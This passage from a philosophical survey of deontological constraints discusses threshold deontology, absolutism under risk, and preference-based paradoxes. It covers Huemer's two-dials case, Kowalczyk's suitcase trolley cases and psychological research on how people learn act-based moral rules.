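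Cook replies that it was wrong to lure him. The police used him to create a situation in which they could use someone else, and saving 100 lives is only just enough to justify the torture by itself. Saving a million might justify both the luring and the torture. Cook also agrees with Alexander that threshold deontologists should not let people make torture permissible by volunteering to stand near the bomb.

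This deals with tricks by the police, but the extra person might wander up to the bomb by accident, and the hostages would have reason to be glad that somebody else was in danger. Similarly, a rescuer who always goes to the larger of two groups may change course when one more person joins the smaller group. But those groups are almost the same size, so the change makes little difference to how many people die. At a threshold of 1,000, one extra person in danger makes a difference of 998 lives.

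Alexander raises a similar problem about what happens after the torture has begun. Suppose the terrorist has 100 hostages in different places, and the police start torturing his mother. He reveals the location of one hostage, so only 99 are still in danger. It seems the police must now stop, having tortured her to save one person. Cook thinks they should continue, because saving all 100 justifies the torture throughout. If the terrorist was only going to reveal 50 locations, the torture was never permissible.

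Cook's answer avoids the absurd result, but it makes what the police may do now depend on what they have already done. It allows officers who have tortured the woman for an hour to continue in order to save 99 people, but would not allow them to start torturing her to save the same 99. From her point of view, the hour she has already suffered is a strange reason to let them go on.

### Why a thousand

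Any particular threshold raises the question of why it is not a little higher or lower. If 1,000 lives are enough to justify torture, it is hard to see why 900 are not. Moore compares this to asking how many stones make a heap. Nobody can name the number, but heaps exist, so a threshold can be real without being exact. But people largely agree on what is clearly a heap, while threshold deontologists disagree about whether fifty lives are enough to justify a killing.

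Moore's comparison of consequences to water behind a dam is more helpful. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) describes Alexander's basic worry that thresholds are alien to deontology and added in desperation to avoid counterexamples. That complaint would be fair if the good results of a forbidden act counted for nothing below the threshold, because it would then be mysterious why they started to count at the thousandth life. But if they always count, as Moore thinks, it is unsurprising that they can eventually outweigh the constraint. He still needs to explain what determines where the threshold lies.

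Cook proposes using people's moral intuitions to set the height of the threshold, and revising it as they think and argue further. He would leave out the intuitions of absolutists and act consequentialists because these conflict with common sense. This makes agreement easier to reach, but only because it excludes the people who disagree most.

Ellis objected that even complete agreement would not help. If everybody accepted a threshold of fifty and nobody could say why, this would be "an utterly bizarre mystery". Cook replies that we would learn from such agreement how people weigh constraints against consequences. We would, but a threshold deontologist also wants to know whether people weigh them correctly.

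### Whether thresholds turn deontology into consequentialism

Threshold deontologists also have to say how to choose once the threshold is passed. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives per killing, and a million people are in danger. Janik can kill one person and save 999,000 of them, or kill 500 people and save all million. If only the number of deaths matters above the threshold, he should kill the 500, because 500 deaths are fewer than 1,001 (the person he kills and the 1,000 he doesn't save). If each killing still has to save 1,000 people, he should kill only the one, because the other 499 killings would together save just 1,000 more.

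It seems much better for Janik to kill only the one. But that answer treats each killing he commits as being as bad as the loss of 1,000 lives, and then picks the option with the smallest total loss. A consequentialist who gave heavy weight to the agent's own killings would reason the same way. The Encyclopedia suggests that sliding thresholds can perhaps be shown to give the same verdicts as such a theory.

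Smilansky makes a milder version of the charge. He thinks that someone who sometimes lets constraints override consequences, and sometimes lets consequences override constraints, is a pluralist and should stop calling herself a deontologist. Cook replies that constraints and consequences don't have equal standing in the deontologist's theory. If the threshold is fifty deaths, Nagel's figure, the constraint has something like fifty times the weight. Cook concedes that a theory with very low thresholds might not deserve to be called deontological. This dispute is partly about labels, and we can't tell from a theory's verdicts alone what explains them, so it matters more whether a deontologist can justify a threshold from her own principles.

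Johnson tries to do this, first arguing that a constraint still applies to people who permissibly break it. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, can save 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars that she will hardly miss. Janik can save 10,001 people from a bomb by killing one. We will admire Claudia if she acts with pride and excitement, but we will worry about Janik's character if he does the same. He should be reluctant to kill, and should afterward mourn the person he killed.

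Johnson calls the fitting emotion "tragic-remorse", a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen de Wijze. It is stronger than the regret of a driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, since Janik chose to kill. It also differs from ordinary remorse, because Janik does not think he should have acted otherwise. Johnson thinks this emotion shows that Janik still respects his victim, contrary to Alexander's charge that he treats the victim as a resource that became available at the threshold.

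The victim might reasonably doubt that Janik's feelings make much difference to how he is treated. A consequentialist, too, could want people to feel terrible after killing someone, and Johnson admits that her account of the emotion alone doesn't rule this out. So she needs to show that respect for persons can justify the killing.

Johnson argues that respect requires us to acknowledge people as well as leave them alone. Acknowledging them means giving them a real place in our deliberations when our choices will affect them. An absolutist can say he has thought about the 10,001, but Johnson finds this insincere if no number of them could change his decision. She thinks we truly acknowledge a person only if there is some situation in which that person would make a difference to what we ought to do. The threshold is still far above five because doing harm is harder to justify than allowing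 it.

An absolutist can accept most of this. If he could stop the bomb without killing anyone, he would do so for the sake of the people it threatened, so they make a difference to what he does. He denies only that they can make it right to kill someone. Johnson's own theory also has trouble passing her test in Janik's case. If the threshold is 1,000, removing any one of the 10,001 people would not change his decision. She shows that a deontologist can care about the people at risk without adding up welfare, but we can't tell from respect for each of them how many it takes to justify a killing.

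### What risk does to an absolute constraint

Absolutists don't have to say how many lives must be at stake before a constraint gives way, but they face a similar problem about probability. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked what an absolute rule forbids when someone isn't sure whether an act would break it. Huemer sets out three possible answers.

If the rule forbids any act with some chance of breaking it, it forbids nearly everything, because almost any act has a tiny chance of killing an innocent person. Courts could never convict anyone either, because they are never certain of a defendant's guilt. If the rule applies only when an act is certain to break it, it almost never applies. The remaining answer is to set a limit on risk. An act above the limit is wrong whatever good it would do, while an act below it may be permissible if enough is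 at stake.

Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* describes the case Jackson and Smith used against such limits. Two skiers are going down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You accept that you should shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but that you must never shoot an innocent one who hasn't noticed the danger. You can't tell which kind either skier is.

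Suppose the limit is 5 percent and each skier has an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent. The limit allows you to shoot each skier, considered separately. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 percent, so if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 7.84 percent, which is over the limit. With 100 defendants who each have an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent, the chance of punishing at least one innocent person is about 98 percent.

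Forbidding only intentional harm to the innocent doesn't avoid this. People usually know what they intend, and you would know that you intended to shoot each skier, but you would still be unsure whether he was innocent.

A better reply is that the rule protects each skier separately. Each can object to a 4 percent chance that you will wrongly kill him, and nobody faces a 7.84 percent chance of being wrongly killed. If the risk to each skier is what makes shooting wrong, there is no reason to add the risks together. This reply fits theories that base constraints on the complaints of individual victims. It also allows the kind of court system most people already accept, which is almost certain to punish some innocent people, provided that the risk to each defendant is low enough.

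Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Deontologists don't let people break a constraint now to avoid breaking it more often later, so they should also judge each choice by its own risk. If you can shoot the skiers separately, you make two choices, even if you kill both with one bullet. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you make one choice with a risk of 7.84 percent, which is above the limit. So you may kill both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them one at a time. Tarsney admits this is very counterintuitive.

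He also offers a principled way to set a limit. Suppose you have a ticket to a big game, but you may have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon. For an absolutist, the possible results rank as follows, from worst to best:

1. You promised, and you go to the game.
2. You didn't promise, and you paint the house.
3. You didn't promise, and you go to the game.
4. You promised, and you paint the house.

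If the chance that you promised is at least 50 percent, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach each level of this ranking or better, and more likely to reach some of them. Choosing the game would then be irrational. Below 50 percent, the game is more likely to reach at least the third level, so this argument no longer rules it out.

The 50 percent limit follows from the ranking, so it isn't arbitrary. But it is far too lax for serious wrongs, since it would allow a judge to punish a defendant who had a 49 percent chance of being innocent. Tarsney therefore presents it as a minimum, and absolutists still have to justify a stricter limit for killing.

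It is also hard to decide what counts as one risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines two commanders who want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4 percent chance of going astray. Both commanders ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3 percent. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 people inside, so he can't ignore the danger and must not fire. If Doris's goes astray, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people inside and the other with 101. Each possibility has a probability of 0.2 percent, so she ignores both and fires.

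Doris should obviously add the two possibilities, and an absolutist can tell her to do so. Barrington's own proposal is to give each outcome a "duty value", rule out acts whose average duty value falls below a threshold, and choose the remaining act with the best expected results. This can permit a small risk of killing someone while ruling out a large one, however much good it would do, but it still requires a decision about where to set the threshold.

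A threshold deontologist can handle risk more easily, because she can multiply a finite weight by a probability. If killing an innocent person counts as heavily as 1,000 deaths, a 4 percent chance of doing so counts as heavily as 40 deaths. Shooting one skier would save only ten people, so she should not shoot. Shooting both would count as 80 deaths against 20 lives saved, so she should not do that either. If the chance that each skier was innocent fell to 0.5 percent, she should shoot either or both. Tarsney thinks that a deontologist who calculates like this has given up most of what made her view distinctive. She would still refuse to kill the bystander to prevent five murders, though, and she doesn't have to explain why two shots that are each permissible would be forbidden together.

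## Consistency tests with preferences, combined acts and unknown identities

An absolutist may have to say that you can shoot either of two skiers but not both. Critics of constraints have found other conflicts of this kind, and some are just as much a problem for threshold deontologists. One concerns what onlookers should hope for. If it is wrong for the protagonist to kill the bystander, should they hope that he refrains?

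### What an onlooker should hope for

Kieran Setiya argued in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018) that if you should not harm one person in order to benefit others, you should generally not want anybody else to do it either. On his view, an onlooker, like the protagonist, should therefore prefer five murders to one killing that would prevent them.

Setiya uses this to argue that a consequentialist can refuse to kill the bystander. According to *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), he defines consequentialism by two theses: (1) you should perform an act whose consequences you should prefer to those of the alternatives, and (2) which consequences you should prefer does not depend on which of the people involved is you. If everyone should prefer the five murders, the protagonist can obey the constraint and satisfy both theses. Dougherty's rule against preventive killings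 likewise gives everyone the same ranking.

A shared preference makes obeying the constraint look less self-absorbed, because someone who refuses to kill would be just as unhappy to see a stranger do it. The preference is still odd, and Setiya recognizes that it has an even odder implication. Two murders are better than five, so an onlooker who prefers five murders to one killing that prevents them should also prefer two random murders to that killing.

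Setiya's defense, which *The Cost of Constraints* quotes, considers the events in order. In his version of the case, someone can save five people by pushing a button that drops an innocent stranger in front of a trolley. Before anyone pushes it, the five are going to die unless somebody kills the stranger to save them. Setiya thinks this situation is as bad as one in which they are simply going to die. "Ethically speaking, the damage has been done", he writes, and pushing the button only adds another victim.

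When Setiya says the damage has been done, he can't mean that the five are beyond help, since everyone would be delighted if the police arrested the murderers. *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020) remarks that deontologists would surely prefer even a death by lightning that saved five people to five murders. So the damage has been done only if every available rescue would wrong somebody. That restriction fits Setiya's verdicts, but it comes close to restating them.

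### Chappell's four outcomes

Richard Yetter Chappell (not Sophie Grace Chappell) turned this preference into an argument against constraints in *Preference and Prevention* (2022). He thinks a constraint matters only if we generally want people to respect it. But he argues that someone who wants this can't also think it very important whether an attempt to prevent the murders succeeds.

*The Cost of Constraints* works through the argument with four outcomes, all of which start from the five-murderers case. In the illustrative scores below, one ordinary murder counts as −1.

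| Outcome | What the protagonist does | Killed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | Five | −5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person and stops the murders | One | Below −5 |
| Failed Prevention | Kills one person to stop the murders, but they go ahead | Six | −6 or higher |
| Six Killings | Kills one person for the sheer hell of it, and the murders go ahead | Six | −6 |

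The argument has six steps:

1. If an act is wrong, the agent should prefer a permissible alternative.
2. Onlookers should generally share that preference.
3. So if it is wrong to kill one person to prevent five killings, everyone should prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
4. Everyone should vastly prefer One Killing to Prevent Five to Failed Prevention. "Vastly" here means more strongly than we prefer that the world contain one murder fewer.
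5. Failed Prevention is not worse than Six Killings.
6. Nobody should vastly prefer Five Killings to Six Killings, because they differ by only one murder.

Steps 3 to 5 arrange the outcomes in descending order, with a vast drop between the second and the third. The drop from the first to the last must then be vast too, which contradicts step 6.

One Killing to Prevent Five has to score below −5 and Failed Prevention can't score lower than −6, so less than one unit separates them. Yet Failed Prevention contains the same killing by the protagonist plus five further murders, which do nobody any good. Five murders would then make less difference than one, which can't be right. A person who cared so little whether the five survived would hardly be taking killing seriously, and the seriousness of killing was supposed to be the reason for the constraint.

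An anonymous commenter on an earlier post, *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017), objects that such rankings sound absurd only because critics assume that the badness of an outcome is built from the badness of its parts. The objection is fair when critics merely observe that five killings are more than one. It has less force against Step 4, which compares two outcomes that are alike except that five more people die in one of them. We don't need a theory of how wrongs add up to see which outcome to hope for.

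### Making more room between five and six

One solution is to lower the score of Failed Prevention. For five murders to make a difference of five units, that score has to be below −10. The five ordinary murders contribute −5, so the protagonist's own killing would have to be more than five times as bad as a murder committed for fun. Dougherty's rule has this result if a preventive killing counts as −10 for everybody, because Failed Prevention then scores −15 and Six Killings scores −6.

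That seems unfair to the protagonist. He kills the bystander in a misguided attempt to save lives, and it is hard to believe that killing him for fun would have been less terrible.

*Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* argues that the badness of preventive killings would also escalate. Suppose that five people are each about to kill someone to prevent five murders, and that you could prevent those five killings and all 25 murders by killing one person yourself. If you must not do so, everyone should prefer the five preventive killings to yours. Each of those is already worse than five ordinary murders, so yours must be worse than 25. With another layer, your killing would be worse than 125 murders.

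A reader of the post suggested that Setiya could avoid treating the protagonist as worse than a man who kills for fun. The killing might not be especially bad in itself, and might simply add one more wrong to five that already count as done. The post's author agreed that this reading was plausible. But it gives One Killing to Prevent Five a score of −6, the same as Failed Prevention, so Setiya would avoid the problem only by treating the survival of the five as worthless.

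A deontologist might instead deny that preferences fit on a single scale. When we compare One Killing to Prevent Five with Failed Prevention, five people have a complaint about Failed Prevention and nobody has one about One Killing to Prevent Five. When we compare Five Killings with One Killing to Prevent Five, the bystander's complaint about being killed competes with five complaints about not being rescued. If each comparison depends on different complaints, the differences need not add up as distances do. This reply is coherent and suits people who base constraints on what individuals can object to. But someone who gives up the scale can't multiply scores by probabilities, which was the threshold deontologist's convenient way of dealing with risk.

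### Whether onlookers must agree with the agent

The more common reply rejects step 2 and gives each person a separate ranking. With the earlier weights of −10 for one's own killings and −1 for other people's, the protagonist scores the four outcomes, in the order of the table, at −5, −10, −15 and −15. An onlooker scores them at −5, −1, −6 and −6. Both now score a successful rescue five points higher than a failed one, and the contradiction disappears.

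An awkward consequence is that the onlooker wants the protagonist to kill. *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) mocks this with a character called Ard, who sees a man hesitating on the footbridge and shouts at him to push. The man tells Ard to do it himself, but Ard says he mustn't, because killing is wrong. When the man points out that it would be just as wrong for him, Ard agrees but says that this is not his concern. Another onlooker, Anders, is horrified at the thought of anyone pushing and tackles the man to the ground. Anders certainly looks more like someone who believes in the rule against killing.

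Ard's view doesn't require the shouting that makes him ridiculous. A reader of the post pointed out that someone can think one horror is less bad than another without cheering for it. If the man walks away and five people die, Ard can be appalled by the murderers and have no criticism of the man. The post's author granted that this reply was available. He was also unsure what to say about the reader's own case, in which six people set out to kill for fun and, if one succeeds, the other five will fail. It seems that any impartial observer should prefer one such murder to five.

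Another reader suggested that Ard could accept a constraint against letting someone die as a means to saving others. He would then also have to tackle the man, though he might wish he had been standing too far away to help. This is a little awkward, but people often do their duty while wishing they didn't have to.

A comment on *A New Paradox of Deontology* raises a problem for Anders. A police chief uses software to plan patrols that minimize murders. She then learns that the best plan works only because it fails to prevent the murder of a serial killer. If onlookers should not want anyone to commit a murder that prevents more murders, she apparently has to wish for a plan under which more people are murdered, a conclusion few police chiefs would accept.

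Published replies to Setiya have attacked the claim that everyone should have the same preferences. Cox and Hammerton, in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021), argue that his proposal misses some features of constraints. Portmore notes in *Consequentializing Constraints* that even Setiya thinks each of us should, other things equal, prefer that someone else break a promise than that we break one ourselves. Neither reply helps Ard much, though, because an onlooker could be specially concerned about her own conduct and still want the protagonist to refrain. Cox and Hammerton themselves find it highly plausible, in the cases they discuss, that what an agent must do is linked to what others should morally prefer her to do.

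Christopher Howard argued that a consequentialism with separate rankings can capture constraints only by getting other normative facts wrong. Hammerton replied in 2025 that Howard's objection rests on faulty intuitions, which come from misunderstanding how the theory is built. Ard could similarly say that when he ranks the killing above the five murders, he is ranking outcomes from his own position and isn't telling the man that it would be all right to push.

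### Whether preferences change after the killing

A defender of constraints might also say that an onlooker never has the conflicting preferences at the same time. Before the protagonist acts, she hopes that he won't kill anybody. Once the bystander is dead, nothing can be done for him, and she strongly hopes that the five will live.

But she can consider the second question in advance. Suppose she learns on Monday that the protagonist will certainly kill the bystander on Tuesday, and that the murderers may or may not go ahead. She should hope on Monday that the plan will work, and just as strongly as she will on Wednesday, since the same five lives depend on it. So she has a strong preference for success over failure from the start, and she has to reconcile it with her preference that he not kill at all.

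### Whether a wrong act can be the one to hope for

Step 1 is also open to doubt. A comment on *A New Paradox of Deontology* distinguishes preferring that something happen from preferring to do it. On this view, the protagonist himself could prefer, in the abstract, that fewer killings occur and still refuse to commit one, because which outcome is worse would not settle what he may do.

*The Cost of Constraints* asks what "wrong" would then mean. If everybody, including the protagonist, should hope that he kills the bystander, why should he care that the killing is wrong? Constraints would only attach the label "wrong" to acts that we all ought to welcome.

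Deontologists can answer this question with Emet's point that the bystander has a claim on what the protagonist does, not on which outcome the protagonist prefers. The discussion of *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* gives the example of a bodyguard who must protect her client from a small injury when she could have saved a stranger from a much worse one. She may sincerely regret that she isn't free to help the stranger, and nobody concludes from this that her duty to the client is empty. The post's author replied that she has a special obligation, which she took on, and not a constraint. That is true, and it is the usual difficulty with applying what we say about promises to our duties to strangers. But if strangers do have claims against being killed, those claims could work in the same way.

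So the argument is strongest against people who agree with Setiya that everyone should prefer the five murders. Deontologists who separate what people must do from what they should hope for can give the five victims their full importance, but they then have to admit that they sometimes hope for a murder. This is uncomfortable, but much less so than being nearly indifferent to whether five people live.

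### Two wrong acts that help everybody

The argument in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer, 2009) doesn't involve preferences. It targets a modest principle that nearly all deontologists accept: some ways of harming a person are wrong even when they produce a greater but comparable benefit for others. A comparable benefit is one of roughly the same kind and size as the harm. The principle is compatible with both absolutism and threshold deontology, and it doesn't specify which ways of harming people are wrong.

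In Huemer's case, Mary works in a prison where electric machines are unjustly torturing two prisoners, A and B. She can't switch the machines off, but she can turn two dials. The first dial increases A's pain and reduces B's by twice as much, and the second does the reverse. Mary turns the first dial and then immediately turns the second. If each prisoner starts at a pain level of 3, this is what happens:

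| Act | Effect on A | Effect on B | Pain afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dial | −1 | +2 | A 4, B 1 |
| Second dial | +2 | −1 | A 2, B 2 |
| Both together | +1 | +1 | A 2, B 2 |

Huemer then argues as follows:

1. If it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do a second thing given that you do the first, then it is wrong to do both.
2. If the deontological principle is true, it is wrong to turn the first dial, because this tortures A more severely in order to help B.
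3. If the principle is true, it is also wrong to turn the second dial after the first, because this tortures B more severely in order to help A.
4. So if the principle is true, it is wrong to turn both.
5. But it isn't wrong to turn both, since both prisoners suffer less and nobody else is affected.

The words "given that you do the first" matter because some acts are wrong only when done separately. A man defusing a bomb may have to cut two wires at once, because cutting either alone would set it off. Cutting only one would be wrong, but if he cuts the red wire, he should cut the blue one too. Step 1 therefore doesn't imply that cutting both is wrong. Mary's case is different, because B can object to her turning the second dial whether or not she has turned the first.

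She can't escape by describing the two turns as a single act, either. Huemer thinks that whether behavior is permissible can't depend on how we divide it up. He compares this to Galileo's objection to Aristotle, who thought that heavier things fall faster. Aristotle's theory implies that a musket ball and a cannonball tied together fall faster than the cannonball alone if we call them one object, but slower if we call them two, because the musket ball should hold the cannonball back. How fast they fall shouldn't depend on what we call them.

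### What a deontologist can say about the dials

The prisoners would presumably agree to the pair of adjustments, so perhaps their consent makes it permissible. But A and B might each be so indignant about being tortured at all that they refuse to agree to any increase. This isn't irrational, since someone might rather have a mugger punch him than shoot him, without consenting to the punch. If the adjustments are permissible only with consent, Mary must then leave both men at level 3, although each would prefer level 2.

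Huemer also argues that the second dial harms B, even though B is still better off than when Mary arrived. He imagines a machine that is breaking down, so its victim's pain is steadily falling. A sadistic guard turns up the current to slow the improvement. The guard is plainly torturing the victim, even though the pain keeps falling.

Mary also cannot say that she is compensating A for what she did to him a moment ago. If I steal $100 from one person, I may not steal $50 from another to pay the first one back.

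A more promising reply is that harmful acts escape the prohibition if they belong to a set that benefits everyone they affect. Huemer calls this ad hoc, with no basis in standard deontological theories. That seems too harsh, because the reply fits the separateness of persons. Taken together, Mary's two acts cause each prisoner one unit of pain and spare him two, much as a trip to the dentist might, so nobody is made worse off for the sake of anyone else's relief.

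Huemer gives further cases against this reply. In one, Mary finds A at level 4 and B at level 1, with only the second dial working, and can't remember whether she or another guard turned the first dial earlier. On this reply, she might have to check the prison's records to know whether she was permitted to help A at B's expense. Huemer finds this very implausible, since the two men are in the same condition either way. In another case, she turns the first dial, quits, and ten years later happens to find the same two prisoners in another prison, where she turns the second dial. Each act seems wrong by deontological standards. Huemer asks why a one-second gap between the acts should excuse her if a ten-year gap doesn't.

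The difference between the two stories may lie in Mary's plan rather than in the length of the gap. In the ten-year story, she had no plan to make things up to A, so she simply sacrificed him for B and later sacrificed B for A. In the original story, she can tell each prisoner that he has to suffer a smaller amount of pain to get his relief. A deontologist who says this has to accept that the history of a situation can affect what Mary may do, and that she may need to look it up. This counts against the reply, but people do sometimes have to find out what happened in the past before they know what they may do, as when someone finds a stranger's bicycle in his garage.

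Huemer writes that consequentialism is the only natural way out of the puzzle, because it permits each turn of a dial as well as both. He admits that this is uncomfortable, since consequentialism also permits the surgeon to kill her healthy patient, and he suspects that every ethical theory may have some very counterintuitive results. According to *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?*, a blog article that extends the puzzle, Huemer is himself a deontologist and has no good solution to it.

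The five-murderers case doesn't fit Huemer's table directly, because nobody can make up for a killing by benefiting the dead victim later. The table does fit cases involving risks of death. One act can raise A's risk of death and lower B's, a second can do the opposite, and the two acts together can leave both people safer.

### Three people in suitcases

Kowalczyk (2023), in *People in Suitcases*, examines a case in which a push makes everybody safer. A, B and C are each shut inside a suitcase. One suitcase is on a footbridge and the other two are on the track below, where a trolley will hit them. Pushing the suitcase on the bridge onto the track would stop the trolley, killing the person inside and saving the other two. You have no idea who is in which suitcase.

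If you do nothing, each person has a two-in-three chance of being on the track and dying. If you push, each has a one-in-three chance of being on the bridge and dying. So pushing halves everyone's risk, and all three would have reason to ask you to do it. But it is also the act that most deontologists condemn in Footbridge. Kowalczyk's argument is a dilemma:

1. Either you may push while nobody knows who is where, or you may not.
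2. If you may, because it improves everyone's prospects, the permission disappears as soon as you see who is on the bridge, whoever it is.
3. A permission like that leads to choices that are worse for some people and better for nobody.
4. If you may not, the constraint makes everyone's prospects worse, and it too leads to choices that are worse for some people and better for nobody.

Kowalczyk concludes that we have to choose between common-sense deontology and a more consequentialist morality, and he recommends the second.

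### If pushing is allowed

Suppose you are permitted to push, but then the suitcase on the bridge opens and you see B. He is safe if you leave him alone and will certainly die if you push, so pushing is no longer in everyone's interest. The same would be true if you had seen A or C. So you can predict, before looking, that seeing who is inside will make it wrong to push, whoever it is.

In another version of the case, the suitcase is so heavy that you need an hour to push it off the bridge, and after half an hour you will see who is inside. You start because pushing is in everyone's interest, but you stop when you see B. B is now mildly traumatized and the two people on the track die anyway, so it would have been better never to start.

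You might avoid this by predicting that you will stop, and so not starting. Kowalczyk describes a case in which predicting doesn't help. It is noon, and everyone will look out of their suitcases by one o'clock. The trolley won't arrive until 1:15. You can drop the suitcase from the bridge now or wait and drop it at one. If you do it now, the two survivors will have to listen to an extra hour of agonized screaming, so waiting would be better for them. But you know that at one o'clock you will see a face and refuse, so the only way to give everyone the better odds is to act at noon. Your future scruples therefore make things worse for the survivors without saving anyone.

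You could instead make a plan at noon to push at one o'clock and then stick to it, even though you can by then see whom you are killing. That gives the best result here, but it means that your right to kill a man you can identify depends on an earlier moment when nobody knew who he would be. Kowalczyk asks how far back that moment can be. Suppose you foresaw in 1990 that in 2020 you would find A, B and C at the footbridge, with one of them on the bridge. Whether your vision included the name of the person on the bridge hardly seems to matter in 2020. Almost any victim was once an unknown member of a group that would have gained from a plan to sacrifice one to save two, so if old plans count, the constraint may rule out very little.

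It is also unclear what counts as knowing who somebody is. The philosopher Caspar Hare imagines seeing a person's red, sweaty ear through a crack in the suitcase that holds him. The ear tells you something about him, and his height or childhood nickname would tell you more. No single fact seems important enough to turn a permissible killing into a forbidden one. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* (2026), an essay defending Kowalczyk's argument, adds that this view gives people a powerful reason to stay ignorant. If you were about to see who was on the bridge, you might have to shut your eyes to keep your permission to push.

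### If pushing is forbidden

A deontologist can avoid all this by forbidding the push from the start. Each person then has twice the risk of dying, even though the rule is supposed to protect people. A defender can reply that someone is in fact on the bridge and safe, and that not knowing who he is doesn't entitle you to kill him.

Hare devised a case that makes this position hard to maintain. A second track runs beside the first, with its own trolley and three suitcases full of sand in the matching positions. Pressing button A moves A to the matching position on the second track. It also makes whatever is on the second bridge fall and stop the second trolley. So A will die only if he was on the bridge. His risk drops from two in three to one in three, and nobody else's changes. Buttons B and C do the same for B and C.

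It seems clear that you may press button A. Pressing it is like performing a risky operation on an unconscious patient who will probably die without it. The same goes for the other two buttons. But pressing all three moves everybody to the second track, where the person on the bridge falls and saves the other two. The push would have had the same result. Anyone who forbids the push has to say that three acts, each good for somebody and bad for nobody, are forbidden together.

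Kowalczyk uses this to show that the prohibition can lead to pointless harm. A timer now controls who goes to the second track, and you can stop it at one of four times or let it run out.

| When you stop the timer | Who moves to the second track |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nobody, and the survivor is mildly traumatized |
| 12:30 | A, B and C |
| 1:00 | A and B |
| 1:30 | A |
| Never | Nobody |

Stopping at 1:30 is better for A than never stopping, and worse for no one. Stopping at 1:00 is better still because it also helps B, and stopping at 12:30 is even better because it helps C. But stopping at 12:30 amounts to pushing, which this deontologist forbids, so she has to stop the timer at 12:00. The result is the same as if she had never touched it, except that she has traumatized the survivor.

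### Asking the people in the suitcases

If the three people can hear you, it is natural to ask them whether to push. If they all say yes, many deontologists would allow it, because they think a person's consent can remove his complaint. When the suitcase opens and B sees that he is the one on the bridge, he will probably change his mind. On this view, the permission then disappears because B has withdrawn his consent.

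Letting people withdraw consent often leads to waste. A patient who drops out of a drug trial halfway through may have suffered side effects for nothing, but we still think the doctors must let her leave. So a deontologist who bases constraints on people's authority over their own bodies can accept that the half-hour of pushing was wasted. That result is bad, but it follows from something we already accept about consent.

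This doesn't help if nobody can speak. The deontologist then has to decide whether it is enough that everyone would have agreed, and Kowalczyk's dilemma returns. The slow trolley case also remains a problem, since all three people would want to bind themselves at noon to a push at one o'clock. If they may do so, B can't simply change his mind when he sees where he is.

### The same problem without any ignorance

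In Kowalczyk's last case, everyone's identity is known. A machine rotates three people, A, B and C, so that one is on the footbridge and the other two are on the track. A is on the bridge first, then B, then C, then A again. You can push whoever is on the bridge, or you can leave, which stops the machine. If you leave at the start, A will be mildly traumatized.

| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Leave while A is first on the bridge | B and C die, A is traumatized |
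| 2. Push A | A dies |
| 3. Leave while B is on the bridge | A and C die |
| 4. Push B | B dies |
| 5. Leave while C is on the bridge | A and B die |
| 6. Push C | C dies |
| 7. Wait until A is on the bridge again | B and C die |

Option 6 seems better than option 7, because C dies in both and B survives in one. But a constraint forbids pushing C when you could leave, so option 5 beats option 6. Option 4 is better than option 5, because B dies either way and A survives. Option 3 beats option 4 because of the constraint. By the same reasoning, option 2 is better than option 3, and option 1 beats option 2. Option 7 is better than option 1, because it spares A the trauma. Every option is worse than some other, so a deontologist who accepts all these comparisons can't permissibly do anything.

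A commenter on the LessWrong essay *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases* observes that many of its examples concern people who combine simple rules with a concern for outcomes, rather than pure deontologists. This is true of the shuffling machine, where the cycle depends on the thought that you may kill someone to save another person if the victim would otherwise die anyway. A strict deontologist can reject this thought, as the German constitutional court did in its ruling on hijacked aircraft. She may then choose option 3, 5 or 7, and there is no cycle. But two people will die when only one had to, and the second death won't save anyone else.

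## What experiments and surveys show about ordinary judgment

All of these arguments rely somewhere on a judgment that philosophers expect their readers to share, such as that it is wrong to kill the bystander. Psychologists have put similar cases to many thousands of people. Their results could undermine constraints by showing that people outside philosophy do not accept them at all, or accept them only because of some bias.

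Most of the experiments involve trolleys, floods or diseases, so they compare killing with deaths rather than with other killings. A strict test must compare one wrong with more wrongs of the same kind. Researchers could ask, for example, whether Anna may lie to one client to stop two colleagues from lying to theirs. *Side Constraints and the Structure of Commonsense Ethics* (Lopez, Zamzow, Gill and Nichols, 2009) discusses the constraints in ordinary morality and the dispute between utilitarians and deontologists about them. Shaun Nichols and others have also approached the question indirectly, by studying how people learn rules.

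### How people learn what a rule forbids

A child who is told not to break promises might think that she must not break her own promises, or that she should keep the total number of broken promises as low as possible. On the second reading, she ought to break a promise whenever this would stop two other people from breaking theirs.

Experiments suggest that people lean toward the first reading. *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which participants saw examples of people violating a rule and then judged new cases. When the examples showed someone causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to similar acts, but not to people who merely failed to prevent such an outcome. Ayars and Nichols report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough to produce this result.

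Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn to expect rules to be about acts, rather than being born with that expectation, because most of the rules they meet are about acts. To test this, they taught some participants three rules against producing an outcome and others three rules against allowing an outcome, then gave everyone a further rule to learn. Their results indicate that people use the violations they have seen to work out what rules are generally like.

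Nichols argues in his book *Rational Rules* that this way of learning is rational. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) explains the argument with dice. A friend has dice with six to ten sides. She picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll is below six. Any of her dice could produce these rolls, but a six-sided die would do so about 11 percent of the time and a ten-sided die only about once in 4,000 attempts. The smallest die that fits the evidence is therefore the most probable.

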